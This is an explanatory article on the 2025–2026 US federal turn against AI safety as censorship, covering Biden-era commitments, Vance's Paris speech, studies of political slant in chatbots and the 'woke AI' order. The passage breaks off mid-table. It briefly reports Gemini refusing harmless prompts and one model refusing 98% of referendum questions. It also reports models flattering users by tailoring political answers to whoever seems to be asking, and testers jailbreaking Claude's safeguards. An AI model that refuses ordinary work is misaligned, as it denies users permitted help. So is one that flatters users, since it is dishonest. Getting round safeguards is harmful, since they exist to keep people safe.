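# The 2025 US federal turn against AI safety as censorship, and its effect on developers' incentives

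## What AI safety covered in US policy before 2025

In 2025 the United States federal government turned against much of what had been called AI safety, a loose term for efforts to keep artificial intelligence from doing harm. President Joe Biden's administration had encouraged those efforts and, in a few cases, required them. After Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, senior officials began to describe much of this work as censorship, ideological bias or a pretext for regulation. Executive orders and purchasing rules followed, along with public pressure on particular companies that develop large language models (LLMs), AI models that learn from large amounts of text and answer requests in ordinary language. The best-known American developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI.

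By 2024, "safety" covered at least four kinds of measures, aimed at different harms. A government can object to one kind without objecting to the others, so it matters which kind a given federal action affected.

### Four kinds of measure

Content rules are a developer's choices about how its model treats political, social and historical subjects, including attempts to reduce bias. A notorious example came from Google in February 2024, three weeks after its Gemini chatbot began generating images of people. Morris (2024), in *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch*, reported that the tool was showing the US Founding Fathers as people of color, and that critics including Elon Musk were calling the company "woke". Google had tuned the tool to show a range of people, and the tuning also affected its images of historical figures. The company stopped generating any images of people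 while it worked on a fix. Raghavan (2024), writing for Google in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, conceded that some of the images were "inaccurate or even offensive".

Misuse safeguards are the training and filters that make a model refuse dangerous requests, such as for help with weapons or hacking. Before Anthropic released an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2024, testers from the US and British governments tried to get past its safeguards with jailbreaks, which are inputs crafted to make a model answer what it should refuse. *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency, reports that the American team succeeded in most cases using publicly available jailbreaks. Earlier research had found the same weakness in other companies'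 models.

Usage restrictions are contract terms in which a developer forbids customers from using its model in certain ways. These terms can apply even if the model would comply with every request. Until January 2024, OpenAI's usage policies banned "military and warfare" uses. The company then dropped that phrase but kept narrower bans, including one on developing weapons. OpenAI chose both policies itself, and other developers set different limits.

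Severe-risk testing means testing a model for dangerous abilities and making its release depend on the results. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, from December 2024, describes such tests by an American and a British team. The American team gave o1 40 public cybersecurity challenges. It solved 45% of them, including three cryptography problems that no other model had solved, while the best comparison model solved 35%. The British team used 47 challenges, most of them private. On those at the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice", o1 solved 36% and the best comparison model 46%. The results of such tests therefore depend on which challenges are used. Developers set the conditions on release in their own safety frameworks, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. These published policies describe which dangerous abilities a developer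 tests for and what it will do if it finds them.

These categories overlap in places. Developers use much the same training to make a model decline a request for a racist joke as to make it decline one for a nerve gas recipe, and NIST acknowledged in its account of the Claude test that "what qualifies as a harmful request is often subjective". But some cases are clearly distinct. People can want to know whether a model can break into a computer without having an opinion on how it should draw the Founding Fathers.

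### The 2023 commitments and the Biden order

Federal policy under Biden mostly did not separate severe-risk testing from content rules. In July 2023 seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made eight voluntary commitments at the White House. The first was to "red-team" their models, which means having testers attack them to find flaws. The "Safety" section of the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists what the red teams were to look for: biological, chemical and radiological weapons, hacking, control of physical systems, models that copy themselves, and "societal risks, such as bias and discrimination".

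In the remaining commitments, the companies promised to share information about risks and attempts to bypass safeguards, and to protect their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. They also promised to pay outsiders who found flaws, label AI-generated images and audio, and publish reports on what their models could do and what they should not be used for. Two commitments dealt explicitly with bias. The commitments said little about usage restrictions. A company had to report inappropriate uses but did not have to forbid them by contract.

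The commitments applied only to models more powerful than any then on the market, so they did not cover the products people were already using. The companies intended to keep them until regulation on the same subjects came into force. When eight more companies joined in September 2023, the White House (2023) called the commitments a "bridge to government action". Apple signed in July 2024. Congress had not passed legislation to replace the commitments by the time Biden left office.

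The Biden administration used an executive order to do what it could without Congress. *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023), which Biden signed on October 30, 2023, set out eight principles for federal AI policy. The first was that AI must be "safe and secure", and the fourth was that AI policy must advance "equity and civil rights". Civil-rights passages appear throughout the order, and its definition of red-teaming covered "harmful or discriminatory outputs" as well as the risks of misuse.

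Most of the order gave instructions to federal agencies, many of them to write voluntary guidance for companies. But Section 4.2 invoked the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over industry for national defense, and told the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from anyone developing a "dual-use foundation model". The order used this term for a large general-purpose model that could pose a serious risk to security, for example by helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, automating cyberattacks or evading human control. Developers had to report their training plans, how they protected the model's weights and the results of their red-team tests. Until the department set other criteria, the requirement applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, which on public estimates no model had yet reached, or 10^23 for models trained mainly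 on biological sequences.

Section 4.2 required only disclosure. It set no pass mark and gave no official the power to stop a release. It focused on severe risks. Until NIST issued guidance on red-teaming, the test results that companies had to hand over concerned biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of software to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication. Bias was not on that list, although the order's broad definition of red-teaming allowed NIST to add it. The order's principles covered both safety and equity, but the part that bound model developers dealt almost entirely with weapons, hacking and loss of control.

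### The AI Safety Institute

The same week, the Department of Commerce (2023) announced the US AI Safety Institute (AISI), a new body inside NIST that the Trump administration has since renamed twice. Its job was to develop standards for testing AI models, evaluate the most advanced ones and work with similar institutes abroad, beginning with Britain's. It had no power to license or fine anyone. Within a year, its consortium had about 280 members, by the department's count.

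AISI had no legal powers, so it needed a developer's consent to test a model before its public release. Anthropic and OpenAI gave their consent in August 2024. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, AISI would receive major new models from each company before and after their release and suggest safety improvements. Jackson (2024) noted in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* that the agreements were not legally binding.

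The evaluations of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 came out of this arrangement. Specialists from the National Security Agency helped with the hacking tests on o1, and specialists from the National Institutes of Health helped with the biology tests. Claude mostly scored well below human experts on biology questions, but it sometimes beat them once the testers gave it bioinformatics software, a result a government would want to know about early. Both companies saw the findings before release and were free to decide how to respond. NIST called the results preliminary because the testers had limited time.

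### Why the promises rested on reputation

Apart from the reporting duty, nearly everything described so far was a promise. *Beyond Training*, a 2026 paper on how to govern AI models in use, describes the enforcement of such promises as resting on "reputation, contract, and bilateral pressure". Suppose that keeping a promise costs a developer C, that outsiders would notice a breach with probability p, and that the developer would lose L if they did. A purely self-interested developer keeps the promise as long as C is smaller than p × L. The size of L depends on whether customers leave, staff resign, investors lose confidence, and governments make trouble for the developer or stop buying from it.

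*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang et al., 2025) broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 signatories on what each had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. The worst results were on the security of model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero.

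These figures measure disclosure, and a company may guard its weights well but have good reason not to say how. Still, if outsiders cannot check a promise, p is close to zero and reputation does little to enforce it. Wang and colleagues trace the problem to the design of the commitments, which included no penalties or monitoring mechanism. They also found that the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading developers, took the six highest places. This could be because companies with the most reputation to lose take more care to keep their promises, but it fits equally well with big AI developers publishing more documents.

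Critics thought the arrangement was too weak. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, argued in the AI Safety Newsletter's *Voluntary Commitments are Insufficient* that companies could violate their safety frameworks "without serious repercussions" and that the profit motive would weaken the frameworks over time. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that competition makes this worse, because developers can rewrite their commitments unilaterally, and when one lowers its standards, the market gives the others a reason to follow. In *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, Wildeford called voluntary commitments a better starting point than people might think, but he also expected that stronger measures would soon be necessary.

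The commitments depended partly on the federal government, which was one of the audiences that made L large. This weakness, slightly different from the one these critics had in mind, was the one that mattered in 2025. When the Biden White House announced the 2023 commitments, it said it would keep reminding the companies of their responsibilities. A later administration could stop reminding them, or could treat some of the promised measures as faults, and either would change developers' incentives without any change in the law.

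### January 2025

Trump revoked Biden's AI order on his first day in office. It is item (ggg) in a list of dozens of revoked orders (Federal Register, 2025), between orders on COVID-19 vaccination for federal workers and sanctions over the West Bank. In the opening section, Trump denounced diversity programs, border policy and "climate extremism" but did not mention AI.

Three days later, an order called *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* gave the reasons. It states that to keep its lead, the country must develop AI systems that are "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas" (Federal Register, 2025). This phrase appears in the statement of purpose, and the order does not define it. The operative sections told officials to review everything that agencies had done under the Biden order, suspend or rescind whatever got in the way of American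 "dominance" in AI, and write an action plan within 180 days. Fortune (2025) noted at the time that the order did not name the policies it targeted.

Neither order required developers to do anything. The phrase about ideological bias is a complaint about content rules, but the only duty on model developers that ended with the Biden order was to report on severe-risk testing. The voluntary commitments, AISI and its two testing agreements formally stayed in place for as long as the companies and the new administration chose to keep them.

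### Timeline, January 2025 to December 2026

- January 20, 2025: Trump revokes Executive Order 14110.
- January 23, 2025: Trump signs the order calling for AI "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas".
- February 2025: Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and xAI publish safety frameworks around the time of the Paris AI summit, as Wildeford recorded.
- February 11, 2025: Vice President JD Vance speaks at the Paris summit.
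- June 2025: The Commerce Department renames AISI the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).
- July 23, 2025: Trump releases the AI Action Plan and signs the order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", both described in Brookings' *Trump’s executive orders politicize AI* (2025).
- December 2025: The White House budget office tells agencies how to write the July order into their contracts.
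- Early 2026: The Pentagon designates Anthropic a supply-chain risk.
- May 5, 2026: The Commerce Department announces testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*.
- September 29, 2026: Trump makes "Super Intelligence" the federal term for AI and technology companies sign a separate accord, as Compton reported in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (2026).

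## Vance's Paris speech and the argument that AI safety is censorship

In his January orders, Trump complained of ideological bias in AI but did not connect it to safety work. Vice President JD Vance linked the two on February 11, 2025, at the AI Action Summit in Paris. The summit was the third in a series that had begun in Britain in 2023 as the AI Safety Summit. Vance opened by telling the audience that he was there to talk about "AI opportunity," not AI safety.

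### What Vance said

The speech lasted about 15 minutes, and Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025) has the full transcript. Vance announced four priorities. First, American AI would remain the "gold standard" worldwide. Second, governments should avoid regulation heavy enough to kill the industry "just as it's taking off". Third, AI had to stay free from ideological bias, and nobody should turn American AI into "a tool for authoritarian censorship". Fourth, AI should make workers more productive, not replace them.

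Vance warned of censorship from three sources. He accused hostile foreign powers of using AI to "rewrite history, surveil users and censor speech", which CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* takes as a hint at China. He also attacked the European Union's Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms, for making American companies take down content and police "so-called misinformation". He criticized the EU's data protection law for its cost, saying that small firms faced endless compliance bills and that some had simply blocked European users. Finally, he warned that the AI boom would fail if "massive players" came to dominate the technology and used it to "censor or control users' thoughts".

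Vance then turned to safety. He asked who was calling most aggressively for AI regulation, and answered that it was very often the companies already ahead. He argued that when a big incumbent asks for safety rules, officials should ask whether the rules would benefit the public or the incumbent. This is a charge of regulatory capture, in which a company shapes regulation for its own benefit, usually against smaller rivals. Officials later made the same charge against Anthropic by name. Immediately afterward in the speech, Vance discussed AI image generators that had shown George Washington as black and American soldiers of the First World War as women. He did not name the company responsible, but The New York Sun's *After a Campaign Against DEI, Trump Administration and Allies Turn Their Attention* attributes the images to Google.

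Within about a minute and a half, Vance moved from censorship to safety regulation to biased pictures. He never said outright that AI safety is censorship, but his supporters drew the connection. *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, published by the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, praised him for rejecting "speech-limiting" regulation. In *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda*, Hodges (2025) argued that excessive aversion to risk fuels ideological censorship.

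Vance did leave some room for safety. Near the end he said he did not mean that "all concerns about safety go out the window", and he promised to protect American AI and chips from theft and misuse. He also distinguished between keeping a predator away from a child online and keeping an adult from an opinion that the government calls misinformation. In *Emergency blog post*, Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher who was in Paris for the summit, inferred that Vance would accept only very light safety rules aimed at the most extreme risks, since he had played down all the others. Brundage admitted that this took some reading between the lines.

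The United States then refused to sign the summit's declaration. According to CSIS, 61 countries and regional blocs signed, including China. DW (2025) quoted the text as calling for AI that is "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy". The Americans reportedly disliked its emphasis on multilateralism and its references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. Britain also refused, but complained that the text did too little about national security. By then the official documents barely mentioned safety, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the summit a "missed opportunity". Because the declaration hardly dealt with safety testing, the American refusal is weak evidence of hostility to it.

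### The argument step by step

Vance gave a speech and not a proof, but his remarks and his supporters' fit together into an argument with four premises:

1. A few companies' chatbots are becoming the place where people look for news and answers. Whoever sets a chatbot's defaults therefore influences what millions of people read.
2. Developers have used those defaults to push a political view, and have called the result safety or responsibility.
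3. Governments have already used the language of safety and misinformation to make social media companies remove lawful opinions. They can do the same with AI.
4. Safety regulation favors big companies, which can afford to comply with it, so it leaves people fewer alternatives if they dislike a chatbot's politics.

The conclusion is that measures presented as AI safety restrict lawful speech or impose a political view, so a government that cares about free speech should stop promoting them and distrust companies that ask for them.

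People with no loyalty to Vance share the fear behind the first premise. In Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture*, the Stanford political economist Andrew Hall points out that technology executives are, for now, left to decide the ideological direction of their models. He thinks this could produce healthy competition among models with different views, or a media system controlled by billionaires.

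Google's image generator is the best single piece of evidence for the second premise. Raghavan's statement for Google described two faults. One was the tuning behind the pictures of the Founding Fathers. The other was that the model had become far more cautious than the company intended and refused some harmless prompts altogether. The second fault got less attention, but it arguably helps Vance's case more, because it shows that caution about dangerous requests can extend to ordinary ones without anyone deciding that it should.

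The third premise comes from experience with content moderation on social media. In February 2021 Facebook began removing posts that claimed COVID-19 was man-made. It dropped the rule in May, when President Biden ordered intelligence agencies to look into whether the virus had come from a laboratory. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Facebook's parent company Meta, told Congress in 2024 that Biden officials had repeatedly pressed the company to remove posts about COVID-19, including humor and satire. The Supreme Court ruled that year that plaintiffs suing over such pressure lacked standing, so it did not decide whether the pressure was lawful. People whose views were suppressed in this period have some reason to be wary when officials and technology companies agree on what is too harmful to publish.

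### Do chatbots lean left?

The second premise is partly a factual claim, and most of the many researchers who have tested it find that models lean left. *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026) reviews several of these tests, including one from 2025 that put 2,500 political statements to leading models. All the models scored left of center, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 was the closest to neutral. Tests outside American politics have found the same lean. In *Large Means Left*, Exler, Schutera and colleagues (2025) gave models the Wahl-O-Mat, a German questionnaire that matches voters with parties. The models matched best with left-leaning parties, and the larger models leaned more strongly.

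*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) describes a study in which Hall and colleagues Sean Westwood and Justin Grimmer put 30 political questions to 24 LLMs from eight companies. More than 10,000 Americans rated the slant of the answers, making about 180,000 comparisons. They perceived nearly all the models as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions. Republicans saw a left slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats saw it in the models of seven. Because Democrats largely agreed, the result can't be explained just by conservatives seeing bias everywhere.

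The differences between companies are harder to fit into the censorship argument. Raters saw the strongest left slant in OpenAI's models, about four times what they saw in Google's. On average, they could not distinguish Google's models from neutral, although Google was behind the notorious images. They saw the second-strongest left slant in models from xAI, whose owner, Elon Musk, had promised an alternative to "woke" AI.

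*The Washington Post* found a similar pattern in June 2026 when it put political questions to the newer models behind several chatbots (Schaul, 2026, *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*). OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers, while Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro gave arguments from both sides in more than 90%, according to AInauten's *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*. Claude Opus 4.8 presented both sides in 57% of its answers and only the left's in the rest, according to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*. xAI's Grok 4.3 gave right-leaning answers more often than any other model did, but it still gave left-leaning ones more often. The *Post* limited answers to 30 words, which probably exaggerated the slant, since a model may omit a side it would have included in a longer answer.

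### Whether questionnaires measure slant at all

Some researchers doubt that such tests measure a political position. People who fill in questionnaires usually have fairly stable views, but an LLM adapts its answers to who the user appears to be. Researchers call this sycophancy, and it could distort the score.

Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, tested six models for political bias, collecting 30,990 responses. They used two political quizzes and 1,540 questions from Pew surveys of Americans, which let them compare each model's answers with those of Democrats and Republicans. With no information about the user, all six models leaned left on all three tests. On the 500 survey questions that most divide the parties, the models were closer to Democrats on 70–77% of items. When the prompt included one sentence in which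 the user claimed to be a conservative Republican, that figure fell to 14–43%, depending on the model. When the user claimed to be a progressive Democrat, it rose only to 85–93%.

Törnberg and Schimmel suspected that the models moved so much further in one direction because they already assumed the anonymous questioner was on the left. When asked which answer the questioner wanted to hear, the models picked the Democrats' answer 75% of the time on average. When asked who was likely to be asking, they nearly always described a researcher, pollster or academic. If Törnberg and Schimmel are right, a standard audit partly measures the model's assumptions about who is asking.

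Alternatively, the model may treat "as a conservative Republican" as an instruction to answer like one. Törnberg and Schimmel concede that this probably plays some part, but reply that the models that started furthest left also moved furthest right, which they would not expect from models with fixed political leanings. But this correlation rests on six models, and a model that starts further left has more room to move right. The stronger result is that the same model gives Democratic answers to one user and Republican answers to another, which counts against the claim that chatbots press one ideology on everybody. It does not fully answer the complaint, because many users never state their politics and so get the model's default answers.

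A second objection is that questionnaires are too abstract, since people seldom ask a chatbot whether it agrees with a slogan. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026) compared two kinds of test in Switzerland. The first was Smartvote, a policy questionnaire that 184 members of the Swiss parliament had also answered. All 66 LLMs landed left of the parliament's center. In the second, leading models voted yes or no on 48 real referenda, using the government's summaries, and most of them agreed most closely with parties of the center and center-right. The average correlation between a party's left-to-right position and a model's agreement with it went from −0.77 on the questionnaire to +0.34 on the referenda, though the second figure was not statistically significant for any single model. Grok voted no on 94% of the referenda, at about the same rate for progressive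 and conservative proposals, which looks more like a bias against change than against either side.

The referendum test also has a weakness, because most of the votes had probably taken place before the companies finished training the models. GPT-5.4 matched the actual result in 97.9% of cases, but it may have memorized some results instead of evaluating the proposals. Barmettler's study is therefore better evidence that the two kinds of test give different results than that the models are centrist.

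Other researchers have studied the tasks people actually give chatbots. *IssueBench* (2025) combines 212 political issues, each framed in three ways, with 3,916 templates from real requests for writing help, producing about 2.49 million prompts. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026) reports that in a similar American test, all the models leaned toward the Democrats. Its own test of six chatbots before Sweden's 2026 election found them drifting toward the Social Democrats, the country's largest party. The models mostly complied when users asked for a particular stance. *Templated or fully synthetic?* (2026) objects that when someone requests an essay in favor of a policy and gets one, the test has measured compliance. GPT-5.4 mini's answers were considerably less polarized when users asked for information or an opinion instead.

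*Polistemics* (2026) tested how well three models relay what German political parties stand for. Under normal conditions, the models scored 94–99% for each party, but gaps appeared when they had incomplete or contradictory information. Even under normal conditions, they did worse on a measure labeled "sanitization", with sizable differences between parties. The parties most affected included the AfD on the far right and Die Linke on the far left, so caution about views outside the mainstream may explain this better than a preference for the left.

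A weaker version of Vance's factual premise holds up. By default, most leading models answer contested American political questions from left of the American center, though how far left depends on the company, the task and the user.

### Where the slant comes from

A measured slant supports the censorship argument only if safety measures cause it, and there is some reason to think they might. Barmettler cites earlier work in which models began near the political center after learning from raw text, then moved left when developers trained them to follow instructions. Developers add most safety training at the same stage, but they also train models then to be polite, useful and pleasing to human raters. None of these studies isolates the effect of safety training.

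*On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) defends training models to be harmless and honest, but argues that such training must make them left-leaning, because inclusiveness, fairness and avoiding harm are progressive values. If that were true, Vance could accept the reasoning and conclude that models should not be trained this way.

The evidence points against the claim that safety teams cause chatbots' political slant. Gab, a right-wing social media platform, built its model Arya on "conservative principles", but in the *Post*'s test Arya still gave left-leaning arguments 12 times as often as right-leaning ones. The Decoder suggests that Grok leans left because xAI trained it on the same data as other chatbots, or on their answers. Neither company had a progressive safety team. Raters saw the models from Google, which runs extensive safety training,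 as the most neutral. Hall and his colleagues also found that a short instruction to be neutral reduced the perceived slant. Such an instruction need not change the safeguards against helping with weapons or hacking, so it seems developers can improve political balance without weakening those safeguards.

Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 98% of the questions in the main test, so Barmettler had to drop it from the main referendum analysis. A developer can avoid taking sides by having its model decline to answer, but critics of censorship should object to that at least as much as to slanted answers.

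### Which safety measures restrict lawful speech

Whether any of this is censorship depends partly on the meaning of the word. In the strict sense, only governments censor. The First Amendment restrains officials, not companies, so a developer doesn't violate anyone's constitutional rights by making its own model avoid a subject. Vance's supporters usually use the word more loosely, to mean a powerful gatekeeper keeping lawful opinions or information from adults. This looser sense is fairer to their argument, and it applies quite differently to each of the four kinds of safety measure.

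Content rules are the easiest case for those who call AI safety censorship. In the Stanford study, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba recommended abolition when asked about the death penalty, and mentioned neither victims' families nor deterrence. A reader who relied on that answer would have missed one side of a lawful debate. But a developer cannot avoid content rules, since an instruction to give both sides is also a content rule. Hall warned in Harrison's article that neutrality is "not a panacea", because some questions have factual answers and a habit of balance can favor the status quo. The dispute is about which rules a model should follow and who chooses them.

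The censorship argument applies only partly to misuse safeguards. Americans can lawfully read a good deal about poisons, explosives and hacking, so a model that refuses to discuss them withholds some lawful information. But developers train models to refuse these requests because of the danger, whatever the user's politics. Such refusals seem compatible with Vance's own distinction between stopping a predator and suppressing an opinion. The same training can also make a model refuse a request for an offensive joke, which is legal in the United States, or a harmless question, as happened with Gemini. These are good reasons for developers to make refusals narrower and more accurate.

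Usage restrictions mostly concern conduct. A customer who agrees not to develop weapons with a model can still read and say anything. But some terms restrict political speech. In January 2024, for example, OpenAI barred customers from building applications for political campaigning and lobbying. Such contracts therefore have to be assessed clause by clause.

Severe-risk testing has the least to do with speech. Testing whether a model can break into a server doesn't restrict what anyone can say. Withholding the model after a bad result would keep a tool from the public, and if officials could order that, their power would start to resemble the power to license publications. Biden's order gave them no such power, though a suspicious reader could have read one item on its reporting list, the use of software to influence events, as covering political persuasion.

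The critics' main charge, which follows from these differences, is that proponents of the censorship argument establish a point about content rules and then extend it to everything called safety.

Defenders of the speech can answer that the White House's 2023 commitments had already grouped bias and biological weapons together under safety. After the fight over social media, conservatives had grounds to expect that an institution built to deal with weapons would eventually concern itself with opinions.

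This reply helps explain the distrust and makes a good case for keeping the measures separate in future, but it doesn't show that a hacking test restricts speech. The warning about incumbents doesn't show that either. Brundage agreed that officials should watch for regulatory capture, but pointed out that people outside the big companies were also warning of serious risks. Brundage added that company leaders were still raising the alarm, although they had little to gain from it under the new administration. The first *International AI Safety Report*, which more than a hundred people had helped prepare under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, had come out shortly before the summit. Brundage considered it well protected from industry influence.

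As a remedy, Vance proposed light regulation, but he also promised that the administration would "ensure" that American AI is free from ideological bias. Mannes, in *The Veep Speaks AI, but to whom?*, thought these aims were hard to reconcile and called perfectly neutral AI a "shibboleth". If the government is to ensure neutrality, some official has to decide what counts as neutral. Hall noted in Free Systems that the administration had not yet explained how to define or measure ideological bias, or how to keep the effort from becoming government censorship, which would be censorship in the strict sense that the First Amendment forbids.

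## What the AI Action Plan and the order against "woke AI" require

The administration began to explain what it meant by ideological bias on July 23, 2025, when the White House released its AI Action Plan and Trump signed Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". The Plan makes recommendations to federal agencies, and the order limits which LLMs they may buy. Neither directly regulates private developers.

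### What the Plan recommends on speech and state laws

AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, reproduces the Plan's text. The short passage on free speech calls for AI systems built "from the ground up with freedom of speech and expression in mind." It recommends that NIST revise its AI Risk Management Framework, that the government change its purchasing guidelines, and that CAISI, the renamed AI Safety Institute, study whether Chinese models repeat Communist Party talking points.

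The AI Action Plan calls for agencies to contract only with developers "who ensure that their systems are objective and free from top-down ideological bias". "Their systems" could be read to include everything a developer makes, even its public chatbot, but the order signed the same day is narrower.

The Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023, is voluntary guidance on finding and reducing the risks of AI. According to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page, drafting took 18 months and involved more than 240 outside organizations. The Plan told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change and diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). This is simple where the framework uses those words but harder where it expresses similar ideas in other terms. For example, the executive summary of NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) warns that AI can worsen "inequitable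 or undesirable outcomes" and lists the management of harmful bias among the traits of trustworthy AI. An editor could keep or cut both passages. In August 2026, more than a year after the Plan, NIST's website still offered version 1.0, with a notice that a revision was in progress. Because the framework is voluntary, the deletions would remove some advice but wouldn't forbid anyone to measure bias.

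The Plan also recommends that agencies that award discretionary AI funding consider a state's "AI regulatory climate" and limit funding if the state's rules might make it less effective. The White House added that the federal government should not interfere with "prudent" state laws, but did not define the word. A state could therefore lose funding over a law requiring tests for severe risks as easily as over one on biased hiring software.

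### The safety work that the Plan supports

Much of the rest of the Plan could have appeared in a Biden-era document. The White House acknowledged that developers often cannot explain why a model produced a given output, which makes AI hard to use where lives are at stake. It proposed that DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, lead a program on interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), control and resistance to attack.

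To improve evaluations, the Plan recommends guidelines for agencies that test their own AI systems, secure sites for trying out new systems in realistic settings, and meetings at least twice a year for agencies and researchers to compare methods. It also recommends testing the most advanced models for risks involving cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. It gives this testing mainly to CAISI.

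Laboratories can order custom-made genetic material from commercial suppliers, so someone who used AI to design a pathogen might try to order the material to make it. The Plan's firmest safety proposal would require institutions with federal research funding to use suppliers that screen the ordered sequences and verify their customers. The Plan recommends enforcing this "rather than relying on voluntary attestation".

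Agencies have acted on at least some of these recommendations. The Plan called for better responses when AI systems fail or are attacked, and in May 2026 NIST held a workshop on the subject with more than 400 participants. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a November bulletin, announced the resulting report, which covers harms from "misuse, malfunction, or unintended actions" as well as cyberattacks.

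These policies are hard to reconcile with a wholesale rejection of AI safety, because the White House attacked content rules but supported testing for severe risks. However, that support consisted of research and cooperation. The biology rule would bind laboratories, not AI developers, and the Plan did not replace the reporting duty that Trump had ended in January.

### Who has to follow the order

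The order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), calls DEI an "existential threat to reliable AI" in its opening statement of purpose and gives three examples. One is the Google image generator, which the order does not name. Another is a model that refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people but made them for other races. The third is a model that told a user not to "misgender" someone even if doing so were necessary to stop a nuclear apocalypse.

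The rest of the order is much drier, and its definitions section does not define DEI or "woke". Frazier, Rozenshtein and DiResta (2025) discussed the mismatch in *Renée DiResta and Alan Rozenshtein on the 'Woke AI' Executive Order*, a podcast from the legal publication Lawfare. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, suspected that different people had written the two parts, with the opening meant for Trump's political supporters, but he had no inside information. Renée DiResta, a researcher at Georgetown University, joked that the second half was like a prompt telling a chatbot to ignore all prior instructions.

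Officials may still use the opening as a guide to what to look for. Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025) reported that David Sacks, the White House official in charge of AI policy, had designed the order with the adviser Sriram Krishnan. Sacks told reporters that "really DEI is the main one".

The order's operative sections bind the heads of executive departments, military departments, independent agencies and wholly government-owned corporations. A developer has duties under the order only through its contracts to supply these bodies.

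The order defines an LLM as a generative model trained on "vast, diverse datasets" to answer users in natural language. The definition sets no minimum size, and it excludes models that only make pictures, even though the order's first example is about pictures. Trump told the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) to list the factors that agencies should consider before extending the rules to other kinds of models or to LLMs they build themselves.

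### The two Unbiased AI Principles

Agency heads may buy only LLMs "developed in accordance with" two Unbiased AI Principles:

- **Truth-seeking.** An LLM must be truthful when a user asks for factual information or analysis. It must give priority to "historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity", and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
- **Ideological neutrality.** An LLM must be a neutral, nonpartisan tool that does not manipulate its answers in favor of "ideological dogmas such as DEI". Developers must not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" in its outputs unless those judgments are "prompted by or otherwise readily accessible to the end user".

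No LLM could meet the truth-seeking principle if officials applied it literally, because every LLM sometimes gets facts wrong. The order requires OMB to allow for technical limitations but specifies no test or acceptable error rate. *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* (Hickok, 2026) adds that LLMs can give many different answers to the same prompt, which makes the standard harder to enforce.

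On the most natural reading, the order's neutrality principle forbids developers from deliberately slanting a model but does not forbid much of the slant that researchers have measured. The principle refers to what developers "intentionally" encode. If a model leans left because of its training data and nobody at the company wanted that, the developer has not encoded the slant intentionally. An agency could still object that the model isn't neutral, although that part of the principle also refers to manipulation, which suggests intent.

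The exception for judgments that the user prompts is easy to apply. If a speechwriter at an agency asks for a one-sided case for or against affirmative action, the model can write it. The exception for judgments that are "readily accessible" is broader, because it lets a developer build in an ideological judgment as long as users can easily discover it.

Section 4 requires OMB to let vendors be transparent about such judgments by disclosing the model's system prompt, specifications, evaluations or other documents. A system prompt is standing instructions that the developer adds to each user's message, usually where the user can't see them. Where practicable, OMB should avoid requiring vendors to hand over model weights.

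Rozenshtein thought this took "a lot of the sting" out of the neutrality principle. He read the order as treating a developer that shows users its system prompt as ideologically neutral. That reading may be too generous. The order offers disclosure as a way to be transparent about judgments, but it makes no such exception to its separate requirement that tools be neutral and nonpartisan, or to its truth-seeking requirement.

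### A system prompt on a disputed question

Suppose an agency buys a chatbot for its staff, and an employee asks whether transgender women should compete in women's sports. The answer will depend partly on the system prompt. These are the likely results for five possible instructions:

| Instruction in the system prompt | Can the employee read it? | Likely result under the order |
|---|---|---|
| Give the main arguments on each side and recommend neither | No | Complies |
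| Favor the case for inclusion | No | Breaches ideological neutrality |
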